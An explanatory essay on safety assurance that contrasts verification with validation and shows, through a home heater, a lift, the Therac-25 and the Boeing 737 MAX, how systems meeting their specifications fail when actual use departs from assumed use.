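# Design, Verify, Validate: Safety Assurance When Actual Use Differs from Assumed Use

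## What do design, verification and validation each establish?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe for how people will use it. Engineers of aircraft, medical devices, railway signals and, more recently, driverless cars divide this work into design, verification and validation. In design, they decide what the system has to do, given an assumed use, meaning the users, tasks, surroundings, duration and conditions they have in mind. In verification, they show that the system meets its specification. In validation, they show that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit actual use, meaning those same factors as they are once the system is in service. A system can pass every test its makers set and still hurt someone if its actual use differs from its assumed use.

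### One heater, from drawing board to living room

Suppose the engineers of a portable electric home heater assume that an adult will stand it upright on a hard living room floor, leave a metre of clear space around it, stay nearby and switch it off after an evening. These assumptions cover what the person does and for how long, as well as where the heater is. If a household keeps the heater in that living room but runs it all night or dries socks on it, the actual use differs from the assumed use.

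Design starts from hazards. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a hot grille with cloth against it. The engineers use the hazard to derive a requirement, a condition in the world that they want the system to bring about or maintain. Here, the requirement is that nothing near the heater catches fire. The heater cannot sense everything near it, so they also write a specification of what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. For example, it must cut the power within two seconds of tipping over and whenever the air at the outlet passes a set temperature. To show that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement, they need an environment assumption, a statement about the world that they take to be true whatever the machine does. One such assumption is that people keep cloth off the grille.

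The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of this work. Before they build, engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements that include how to test each safeguard. Design produces documents and a conditional argument that a heater matching the drawings would be safe in a home like the one the engineers imagined. It does not establish whether the factory's heaters match the drawings or whether real homes match the imagined one.

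Verification checks whether the heater matches its specification. *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as the four methods for doing this. The engineers test the heater by timing the cut-off in two hundred tip-overs, analyse it by calculating the outlet temperature from the airflow, inspect it by looking for the warning label, and demonstrate it by having someone work the switch in front of them. They generally work in a controlled environment, which helps them trace a failure to its cause. The resulting evidence is good in that each clause of the specification has a recorded pass or fail, and another laboratory could repeat the work. But the specification does not cover laundry, so none of the tests that the engineers derive from it involve laundry, and repeating those tests more times would not change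 that.

Harsher tests would not help much either, because engineers would still be testing for conditions they had already thought of. NASA separates validation from qualification, in which engineers run part of the verification programme at the extremes of the anticipated conditions. For example, the heater's makers could run it in a very hot room at well above mains voltage and learn that it can tolerate more heat and voltage than they expect it to meet in use.

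Suppose the manufacturer validates the heater by lending prototypes to forty households for a winter and visiting to see how they are used. Nine of the households dry clothes on the heater. Every unit still meets its specification, but the assumption about its environment was wrong. NASA's *Product Validation* describes what happens when a product passes verification and then fails validation. The project reviews the requirements, the design, the operational scenarios, the number and skills of the users, and the training, and it negotiates changes with the customer. Sometimes the project is cancelled. The heater manufacturer could redesign the grille so that it stays cool enough for cloth, or could narrow the stated use with a label that forbids drying laundry on the heater.

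The label is cheaper, but it rests on a new assumption that people obey labels. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reports a similar case from his students' term papers on recent software projects. A programmer had believed that users who were given rules for entering data would enter it correctly, and she had not anticipated what their errors could do to the database.

Even a good home trial leaves some questions unanswered. The visitor observes real people, but only in forty households, over one winter, and with a product that is new to them. The visitor doesn't learn how people use the heater in their third winter, or how a tenant uses it after finding it in a cupboard without its manual.

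### Boehm's distinction and the official definitions

Barry Boehm of the defence contractor TRW also gave the field its best-known way of telling verification from validation. A developer asks "Am I building the product right?" when verifying and "Am I building the right product?" when validating.

Boehm's formal definitions, which UC Irvine course slides reproduce from a 1984 article, don't quite match his two informal questions. He defines verification as determining whether the products of one phase of software development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Read literally, the second definition only requires checking the software against a written document. If the document leaves something out, a product can comply with all of it and still be the wrong product.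 The informal questions are better on this point. Boehm had already recognized the problem in 1979, when he wrote that engineers who turn an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program have not met their full responsibility. They must also help to develop an appropriate specification and make sure the result is useful to people.

NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that the product complies with each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. It checks the product against the concept of operations, a description of how people will use the system in service.

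Two examples in the handbook show how small the difference between verification and validation can be. To verify a requirement that the pilot can reach all the controls, engineers can have a pilot do flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up. To validate an expectation that the pilot can read the controls in low light, they can dim the lights in a mock-up and have the pilot do flight tasks there. The activities are nearly the same, but the first tests a written requirement and the second tests an expectation about flying in the dark. If someone later writes that expectation down as a "shall" statement, testing it becomes verification. What counts as verification therefore changes as engineers learn about use and add what they learn to the requirements.

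The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) takes its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its handbook, as quoted in *ETLS 509* (Engelman, 2016), defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use or application. The current standard for the whole life of a system, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, is in its second edition (ISO, 2023). It keeps verification and validation as separate processes and lists between them a third, transition, which moves the system into its working setting. The fullest definition of validation comes from the 2015 edition, as given in *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, the profession's online guide to its body of knowledge. It covers the activities that give confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives in the intended operational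 environment. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as comparing the system with its required characteristics. The two entries restate Boehm's questions as statements, that the right system was built (validation) and that the system was built right (verification).

The definitions of verification more or less agree. The definitions of validation share a weakness, which is the word "intended". A manufacturer that validated strictly against intended use could test only in tidy living rooms with a metre of clear space, and would never encounter a sock on the floor. For safety, validation has to compare the product with actual use, whether or not anyone intended it. One of NASA's software definitions comes closer to this. It includes in validation whether a product solves the right problem, and gives as one example whether the product uses "the proper system assumptions".

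Engineers describe what they intend software to do in a functional specification as far as they can, but no document can capture it completely. The intention is an informal notion and has to remain partly so, according to *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter that introduces the definitions in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508.

### Two activities under one name

Engineers use the word "validation" for two activities that may happen years apart. Early in a project, it means checking the requirements, which Pezze and Young's textbook describes as looking for discrepancies between actual needs and the analysts' specification. Late in a project, it means trying the finished system with representative users in representative surroundings. *Validation*, Armstrong's 2011 talk to INCOSE's annual symposium, reproduces a four-way table by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek that separates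 the activities. The table is filled in below for the heater.

| | The written requirements and specification | The finished heater |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is "cut the power within two seconds of tipping" clear, consistent and testable? | Do the sample heaters cut the power within two seconds? |
| Validation | Are two seconds short enough for the carpets people own, and is tipping the accident that matters most? | Do ordinary households get through a winter with it without burns or fires? |

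People often mistake the upper left cell for the lower left one. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, shows how to turn a vague requirement into a testable one. "Real-time response to status queries" becomes an answer within two seconds for one type of query and within ten seconds for another. This makes verification possible, but it doesn't establish whether two seconds is the right figure for the person waiting. Armstrong describes a discussion that was supposed to validate a maximum delivery time for messages. It covered a possible conflict with a requirement on data reliability, but not whether the specified time made any difference to operations.

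Some organisations use "validation" for only one of the two activities. According to Armstrong, the 2006 systems engineering manual of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits validation to assuring that requirements are correct and complete, and treats the other activities elsewhere under other names. A guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services defines validation as conformity with the client's requirements, which is hard to distinguish from verification. So "validated" in a safety document could mean that somebody reviewed the requirements or watched users at work.

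Armstrong thinks the idea is eroding in practice. When he asked engineers in his classes to name validation risks and early ways to reduce them, most named technical risks of missing the specification. Their remedies were mostly more verification, through extra testing and design margin. Few proposed visiting a site or giving users a prototype. During company appraisals, he heard that validation was something the customer does. These are one teacher's impressions, without counts, but they are plausible because it is easier for engineers to work to a fixed specification than to other people's habits.

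Reviewing requirements and trying out the finished product have different weaknesses, which is a reason to do both. A review is cheap and happens while changes are still cheap, but the reviewers are judging a description, and the people who know the surroundings best may not recognise their own work in it. A trial lets people use the actual product, but by then the tooling exists and the launch date is set, so changes are harder to make. NASA wants the anticipated operators to take part in validation whenever possible. Anyone who stands in for them should match them in physical size, skills, training, clothing and tools.

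### The V-model, and why the steps repeat

The standard picture of this is the V-model. The left arm of the V lists the descriptions from top to bottom, general to particular: customer requirements, system requirements, subsystem requirements and component requirements. Engineers build the product at the bottom. The right arm lists the tests from bottom to top: component test, subsystem test, system test and acceptance test. Each test sits opposite the description it checks. For the heater, a bench test of the thermostat checks the thermostat's specification, the tipping test checks the specification of the whole heater, and the winter trial checks the first account of what households need.

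An engineer who has to name the matching test while writing a requirement soon discovers which requirements nobody could test. But if the acceptance test only compares the product with the customer requirements at the top of the left arm, a product that meets the wrong requirements will still pass. A version of the diagram by the systems engineering author Buede, which Armstrong includes in his talk, guards against this by adding checks on the way down. It separately labels the validity of the concept, the requirements and the design, and then operational validity once the system exists.

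Development rarely happens in a single pass, although the V diagram and the older "waterfall" of successive phases both show it that way. In 1983 Boehm called the waterfall chart an oversimplified model. His 1979 paper cites an IBM software organisation that produced about a million instructions a year. IBM set the requirements itself, yet 25% of them still changed during development on the average project. Some requirements change because the developers understand the job better as they work through its details. Many change for outside reasons, such as when a regulator wants new reports or the users' organisation restructures. Either kind of change can alter the assumed use, and then some of the completed tests no longer apply to the product that people will receive.

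Cost is also a reason to validate early. Using data from TRW, IBM and other companies, Boehm argued that requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors on large projects, and that an error costs more to fix the later it is found. He concluded that every phase should have its own validation, and that users should see draft user manuals and prototypes long before delivery. One of his examples from 1979 is a well-structured, modular system that was meant to respond in real time but could not do so under the users' workload. Examining that workload early would have revealed the problem.

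Boehm also argued against skipping this and adjusting a first version after release as users complain. Once a product is in operation, people work out their own ways around its faults, and these habits become extremely hard to change. Some medical information systems were scrapped rather than adjusted because doctors found the first version so unacceptable.

INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram of the whole life cycle, shows validation continuing after development and delivery with the question "Do we still have the right system?"

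### Writing the assumed use down

Engineers can easily lose track of an assumption that changes several times during development, so they need to record it. For automated systems, part of that record is the operational design domain, which states the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which engineers design the system to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system designed only for freeways in daytime and good weather. Ideally, such a system detects when it is outside its domain and does not operate there, though a detector that relies on machine learning will itself make errors.

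Assumed use covers roads and weather, and also whether the person in the driver's seat watches the road and still does so after three hours. A car can be on a dry freeway at noon, well inside its domain, while its driver behaves in a way the designers did not expect.

Machine learning makes the record harder to keep. According to the National Academies, a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a conventional component's written functional specification. Some assumptions about use are therefore present only in the choice of examples. If every training picture of a stop sign shows a clean sign in clear weather, the designers have assumed clean signs and clear weather, perhaps without noticing.

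An assurance case, or safety case, should bring all this work together. It is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. An assurance case for the heater would claim that the heater does not set fire to its surroundings. The tipping and overheating tests would support the part of the argument about the machine. The winter trial would have to support the part about cloth and grilles, but it does not, because nine of the forty households dried clothes on the heater.

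The words "for a given use" matter most when somebody wants to use a proven product somewhere else. NASA's *Product Implementation* tells projects not to rely on the pedigree a product earned in its original application. The product has to meet the new system's verification and validation requirements. If the manufacturer decided to sell its heater for caravans, the tipping records would still describe the same machine. But a caravan sways, has no metre of clear space and may have people asleep in it, so the engineers would have to start again from the hazards.

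## Why can a system that meets its specification still be unsafe?

The heaters in the winter trial met their specification, but some households dried clothes on them. The mistake was in the step from "the heater cuts its power when it should" to "nothing near it catches fire", because that step also depends on people. In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave put this step into a short formula. Zave traces the work to a paper the two of them wrote in 1992, and its mature form to their "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" of 1997. In the same year Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the formula as:

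E, S ⊢ R

### What the symbols mean

R is the requirement, such as a lift stopping level with the floor. S is the specification of the machine, and E is the set of assumptions about its environment. The comma means "together with", and the turnstile symbol, ⊢, means that the right side follows logically from the left. So if the world is as E describes and the machine behaves as S describes, the requirement holds.

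S and R are usually about different things. A lift controller is wired to the motor switch and to sensors in the shaft. Jackson calls the events at these connections shared phenomena, because they happen both in the machine and in the world. The car's exact position is not shared with the controller, and neither is a passenger giving up and leaving. S may mention only shared phenomena, because a machine can't respond to something that never reaches it. R is typically about things outside the controller's direct reach, such as where the car comes to rest, and only E connects these to S.

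Jackson insists that this relation is an entailment and not an implication. The implication "if E and S, then R" might be true of one building by luck, or because of a fact that nobody wrote down. With an entailment, a person who has never seen the building can deduce R from E and S alone. This strict demand helps with safety because any fact the deduction needs must be written into E, where somebody can check it.

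*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses traffic lights as an example. The specification, S, is that the lights never show green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement, R, is that crossing traffic does not collide. R does not follow from S alone, because a driver can go through a red light. The deduction also needs the assumptions, E, that drivers obey the signals, their cars work and the power stays on. Even with these assumptions, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler tell their students that the argument is "hand-wavy". Jackson argues that it has to be, because any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A conclusion about R can therefore be no more accurate than the match between the words in E and the things they describe.

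Verification of the machine involves only S. Jackson requires that engineers be able to show that a specification is satisfiable without relying on any property of the environment. Programmers can then build and check the controller without knowing anything about passengers or how far a lift coasts. This division of labour is sensible, but it also means that even perfect test results are no evidence about E, since they would be the same if part of E were false.

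### A lift that stops in the wrong place

Jackson works through the case of a lift going up. His environment assumptions include these facts about the equipment:

- If the controller switches the motor on with its polarity set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the controller switches the motor off while the car is rising, the car coasts another 8 inches and halts.

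The specification follows from these facts. The controller must set the polarity to "up", switch the motor on, wait until the sensor at the requested floor turns on, and then switch the motor off. Suppose the requirement is that the car stops within half an inch of the floor, so that nobody trips (the half inch is an added figure, not Jackson's). Counting heights below the floor as negative, the sensor turns on at −8.25 inches and the car coasts 8 inches from there:

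−8.25 + 8 = −0.25

The car stops a quarter of an inch low, which is within the limit, so R follows from E and S.

Now suppose that wear in the machinery lets the car coast 10 inches:

−8.25 + 10 = +1.75

The car stops one and three-quarter inches above the floor, and a passenger stepping out could fall. The controller still met its specification, which requires it to switch the motor off when the sensor turns on. It would pass again if the manufacturer repeated every laboratory test, because the tests feed in a sensor signal and check the resulting motor command, and neither has changed.

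In this case, if the sensor is on only within its stated band, the controller can detect it turning off again as the car passes 0.25 inches above the floor. A different specification could have used that signal to bring the car back down. The engineers had no reason to write one, because under their assumptions the car never gets that high.

### Four failures

A false assumption is one of four things that can go wrong, and each needs a different kind of check. The table gives an example of each for the lift.

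| What is wrong | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine violates S | The controller waits half a second after the sensor turns on before it cuts the motor | Verification, by testing or analysing the controller |
| E is false | The car coasts 10 inches instead of 8 | Validation, by measuring real lifts carrying real loads |
| R omits something safety needs | R covers where the car stops, but not whether the doors can close on an arm | Hazard analysis, and validation of the requirements with people who use and repair lifts |
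| R does not follow from E and S | S tells the controller to cut the motor when the sensor turns off, so the car stops 8.25 inches high | Checking the argument, by proof, calculation or review |

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, divides four matching checks between validation and verification. Validation covers whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. Verification covers whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification, given those facts, satisfies the requirements. Calling the last check verification is reasonable, because an engineer can do it at a desk. But a test report on the machine doesn't cover it, and a reader who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell whether anyone did it.

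Easterbrook adds that checking a program against its specification is entirely objective if the specification is precise enough, and that engineers could conceivably automate it. They cannot check for missing requirements in this way. A proof that an elevator stops level with the floor does not protect someone whose arm is in the door, however rigorous the proof is.

When engineers cannot complete the argument, Godfrey and his co-teachers give three possible reasons: the requirements may be unreasonable, the system may do too little, or the engineers may be assuming too little about the environment. Sometimes no specification would work. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional equipment cannot identify who pressed a button or who left, so the building would need new equipment before any software could do this.

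The easiest way to repair an invalid safety argument is to add an assumption, but this is dangerous. If the numbers for the lift don't work out, an engineer can make the argument valid by adding to E the assumption that the car coasts exactly 8.25 inches. The lift hasn't changed, and the new assumption is false. A reviewer could have caught the invalid argument by reading it, but someone has to measure the lift to catch the false assumption.

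Safety can also depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. A control panel that showed a valve as shut when it was open contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Jackson, the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. He blames the lack of an explicit definition of "shut". The operators' safety depended on the assumption that the valve always moves when the current changes.

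### Which assumptions are likely to be false

Some parts of E are more reliable than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates three kinds of statement that engineers use in such arguments. Domain properties hold because of natural laws or physical constraints, such as a lift car being unable to leave its shaft. Domain hypotheses describe the world but may turn out to be wrong, such as the hypothesis that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. Expectations describe what people or other components ought to do, such as a driver pressing the accelerator to set off, but the machine cannot make them do it.

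Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave. But he notes that engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a driver who has parked on a hill and turns on the air conditioning could release the brake. The software and the sensor reading would both be correct. An engineer who studied only the brakes and pedals would probably miss the problem, so van Lamsweerde wants the study to include air conditioning.

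An assumption can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook describes a door that unlocks when someone types a valid password. The requirement is that only authorised people get in, and the environment assumptions are that they remember their passwords and keep them secret. These assumptions may hold well enough in an office. In a care home for the elderly, residents who cannot remember their passwords share them, and the same software no longer keeps unauthorised people out. A developer may still rely on such an assumption to simplify the design, but this restricts where the system can be used safely, so Easterbrook wants the assumption recorded.

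### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Engineers who build a system from many parts often write the relation between E, S and R into a contract for each part. In an assume-guarantee contract, the assumption, A, is what the part needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee, G, is what the part will deliver if A holds. For the lift controller, A could be that the sensor turns on 8.25 inches below the floor and the car coasts 8 inches, and G could be that the car stops within half an inch of the floor.

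Contracts let companies work separately. The controller's maker relies on an 8-inch coast, and the motor's maker guarantees one, provided that the load stays under some limit and a mechanic services the motor every year. Each guarantee supplies what the next maker assumes. But the chain has to end somewhere, usually with assumptions about the mechanic, the passengers or the weather that no contract guarantees.

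The contract has the form "if A, then G", so a part breaks it only when A is true and G is false. If A is false, the part satisfies the contract whatever happens. A controller that drove the car into the roof whenever the coast differed from 8 inches would satisfy the same contract as one that stopped the car gently and called a mechanic. A customer who has verified only the contract therefore does not know which of these controllers has been installed.

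Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to ask what happens if each assumption fails. Godfrey and his co-teachers tell students to consider both how likely the failure is and how serious its consequences would be. Where power cuts are rare, the designer of a traffic light may decide to ignore them. Where they are common, the specification can require a backup battery to power flashing red lights in every direction, so that drivers treat the crossing as a four-way stop. A design can depend on fewer assumptions, but it can't eliminate them. Steel walls that rise out of the road on red, which the slides also suggest, would remove the need to assume that drivers obey the light, but they would still need power.

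### How far can the world depart from E?

A system can be safe even when an assumption is false, because many designs have some slack, and engineers can often calculate how much. With a limit of half an inch, the lift meets its requirement for any coast between 7.75 and 8.75 inches. The original argument assumed exactly 8 inches, which was stricter than necessary. A building manager who knows the range can measure the coast once a year and call a mechanic when it reaches 8.5 inches.

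Older branches of engineering routinely plan for conditions beyond those they expect. Civil engineers work out how much load a structure can take beyond the expected amount, and aircraft engineers define an envelope outside normal conditions within which the aircraft is still safe. In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, the computer scientist Eunsuk Kang (2021) wants software engineers to do the same. Kang starts from Jackson's formula and replaces E, the expected environment, with E′, an environment that departs from it. If the requirement R no longer follows from the specification S and E′, the task is to find a new specification S′ that, together with E′, ensures R.

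Zhang, Garlan and Kang had already published a way to calculate which departures from assumed use a design tolerates. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (2020) applies it to a simplified radiotherapy machine resembling the Therac-25, whose overdoses killed several patients. The machine delivers either an electron beam or X-rays, and the X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much current. A part called the spreader must be in the path of the X-rays to weaken them. The safety requirement is that the machine never delivers a beam in X-ray mode with the spreader out of place.

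The researchers describe the machine as a set of states, such as "editing" or "switching to electron beam", and the actions that move it between them. They describe the expected operator in the same way. She selects a mode, presses Enter to confirm it, and presses a key to fire. A model checker, a program that explores every combination of states the two descriptions can reach, confirms that the requirement always holds with this operator, which is where ordinary verification would stop.

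But an operator may select X-rays by mistake, press the Up key to go back, select the electron beam, confirm and fire. If she fires before the machine has finished changing modes, it delivers X-rays with the spreader out of place. This is one of the ways the real Therac-25 gave fatal overdoses.

To find out which departures are safe, the researchers' tool calculates the weakest assumption, W, which is the largest set of operator behaviours for which the machine still meets the requirement. The tool first combines the model of the machine with a model of the requirement that has an added error state. The combined model enters this state whenever the requirement fails. The tool then hides the machine's internal steps. If hidden steps alone can lead from a state to the error state, no operator could prevent the failure, so the tool treats that state as an error too. It then merges states so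 that each sequence of key presses leads to a single state. Finally, it deletes the error state and every key press that leads into it. The remaining sequences make up W.

The tolerated departures, which the researchers write as Δ, are the sequences in W that were not part of the expected behaviour:

Δ = W − E

This set can be infinite, because an operator could switch between two screens forever. The tool therefore groups the sequences by where the operator first departs from the expected task and which key she presses there, then reports the shortest sequence in each group. It can also match a sequence to a catalogue of human errors, such as skipping a step, repeating one, or doing something at the wrong moment.

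The researchers then changed the design so that the operator can fire only after the machine has finished changing modes. The new model has the same 19 states as the old one and 42 transitions instead of 40. In under a second, the tool found three groups of departures that only the new design tolerates, including the correction from X-rays to electron beam. It found none that only the old design tolerates. Verification had not revealed this difference, because both designs passed it with the expected operator.

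Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, found a similar difference between models of two real machines. The older machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that stopped the X-ray beam from firing until the right part had moved into place. The designers of the Therac-25 left them out because of their cost. Both models are safe when the nurse works as expected, but the Therac-20 model tolerates strictly more departures from that behaviour. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's terminal software to ignore key presses until the part was in place, the two models tolerated the same departures.

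Jackson classes the Therac-25 differently, as a case of fairly straightforward programming errors. Both accounts can be right, depending on what the specification covers. The Therac-25 violated S if S defines how the machine must respond to keys pressed in any order. If S covers only the expected order, the machine met S and the operator's behaviour made E false. A manufacturer could therefore reclassify a software fault as a user error by writing a narrower specification, without changing the dose the patient receives.

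### What the analysis leaves out

The method covers only departures that the model can express, but it checks every order of the modelled actions, including orders that nobody thought of. When Zhang and his co-authors applied it to a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable network, it found 107 groups of tolerated departures. Their list of faults, which covered lost, duplicated and corrupted messages, accounted for 99 of them. In the other eight, the sender received acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent, which could happen on a malicious network. The researchers had not known that the protocol could tolerate this.

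A tool of this kind cannot examine an action that is missing from the model. The operator in the radiotherapy model can press five keys, but she cannot switch off the power, treat the wrong patient or ask a colleague to take over halfway through. The 2023 version has the same gap because it defines a departure as an extra transition that uses only states and actions already in the model. If the heater's engineers had modelled only standing it up, tipping it over and switching it off, the tool would have examined every order of those three actions but no case involving a sock.

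A design can also look robust because its requirement is weak. Zhang and his co-authors were surprised to find that a naive protocol, designed for a perfect network, could tolerate corrupted messages. Their requirement was only that inputs and outputs alternate, so the protocol could meet it even if the wrong bit arrived. When they strengthened the requirement for the radiotherapy machine, so that it also had to avoid giving too small a dose, the original design tolerated fewer operator errors.

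The 2020 method also covers only things that must never happen, such as an overdose, and not things that must eventually happen, such as the patient getting treatment. The models have discrete states and no probabilities, so the analysis identifies which departures are safe but not how often they occur. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2021) instead measures a program's tolerance by comparing probability distributions of observed data. In the worst case, doubling the number of environment states in the 2023 method squares the bound on its running time, which is manageable for a keypad but not for a city street.

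Even with a perfect tool, engineers would have to decide which departures from the assumed conditions a system should tolerate. Kang accepts that no practical system will tolerate all of them, because each protection adds cost and complexity. He thinks a driverless car should cope with failed sensors and extreme weather, but that it is unrealistic to expect it to cope with a driver who is deliberately trying to hit it. The assurance case should record what the engineers decide.

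### Installing the system changes E

Jackson adds that E has to describe the world as it will be after the machine is installed and working, because a new system almost always changes its surroundings significantly. He says that traffic patterns and human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. If the engineers predict them wrongly, their environment assumptions eventually prove false, even if every one of them was true when it was written.

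The lift could change its own environment in this way. Suppose the old lift was so slow that people going up one or two floors took the stairs. The engineers measure the loads it carries and use them to calculate how far the new car will coast. Because the new lift is fast, people who used to take the stairs start riding it, and the loads no longer match the measurements. Similarly, if the manufacturer redesigns the heater's grille so that it stays cool enough with a sock on it, more households may dry clothes on it, and some of them will try a thick wet towel that blocks the air.

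Van Lamsweerde therefore has analysts study both the world as it is and the world as it will be with the machine in it. He also suggests looking further ahead, to what drivers will want once they are used to an automatic handbrake. By then, drivers may also have stopped checking whether the brake is on. Assumptions about skill and attention, such as Boeing's about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault, are especially likely to become wrong as people adapt to the machine.

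A trial that lasts one winter, like the heater's, ends before people form habits of this kind. Engineers have to predict that part of E and then monitor whether the prediction holds once people are using the system.

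## How have verified systems failed when use differed from what was assumed?

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a particular fault in the flight controls. Two of the aeroplanes crashed after that fault occurred, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the first, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined how the assumption had entered the design. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), draws on the preliminary accident reports and is the source for most of what follows about the aeroplane.

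### How an assumption about pilots set the requirements

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During early design work, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aeroplane flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Part of Boeing's remedy was a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

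MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabilizer when the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. To judge how dangerous this would be, its engineers had to predict what the pilots would do. They made four assumptions:

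- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, for example by moving the stabilizer back.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the FAA. In one guide, the FAA assumed that the pilot would act immediately, so the extra forces that make the aeroplane hard to control are "not considered to exist for any significant duration".

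On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", the second least severe of four classes ("minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic"). "Major" meant that the hazard would rarely occur and could reduce the crew's control, remove some of the system's redundancy or add to the crew's workload. The class determined the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing had to verify that every system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a "major" hazard, and demonstrate this to the FAA.

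A higher hazard class would have changed what Boeing had to verify. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that no single fault in a civil aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time and had classed the hazard as "catastrophic", a design in which one bad sensor could start MCAS would have broken that rule, and an engineer could have seen this from the drawings.

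The false assumption therefore did more damage than the one about the coasting lift, because it also helped determine the specification. More thorough verification would have given Boeing more confidence that its systems were good enough for a "major" hazard, but it could not have shown that "major" was the wrong class.

### A simulator trial without the faulty sensor

Boeing tested the assumption by exposing pilots to the hazard in an engineering flight simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the wheel beside them turn as the stabilizer moved, felt the control column become heavier, and saw the nose going down.

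The simulator trial reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the other cockpit effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing told the NTSB that the trial was about how pilots respond to the movement, whatever its cause, so one trial would seem to cover every cause. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and triggers alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB did not find these effects in the stabilizer safety report it reviewed.

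The trial was a form of validation with real pilots, but its designers had the same incomplete picture of the fault as the people who wrote the assumptions. Both groups pictured the stabilizer moving and nothing else going wrong. A pilot with only one strange thing to explain will probably explain it correctly. The trial could support the assumption for that pilot, but repeating it with more pilots would still have provided no evidence about a pilot whose column is shaking and whose instruments disagree.

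Boeing had another opportunity to find the mistake in March 2016. It had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and it now decided to revise the system to improve how the aeroplane handled near a stall at low speeds. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes MCAS as growing from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. The team asked whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the consequences of modifying MCAS for a different situation.

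### What the crews faced

Three crews flew with the fault. The first was on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, where the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started as the aeroplane lifted off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, and they reversed the movement. This happened several times before they noticed the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches, turned it on again, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three emergency checklists and flew to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

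On the aeroplane's next flight, Lion Air 610, a different crew had the same sensor disagreement. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, the stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

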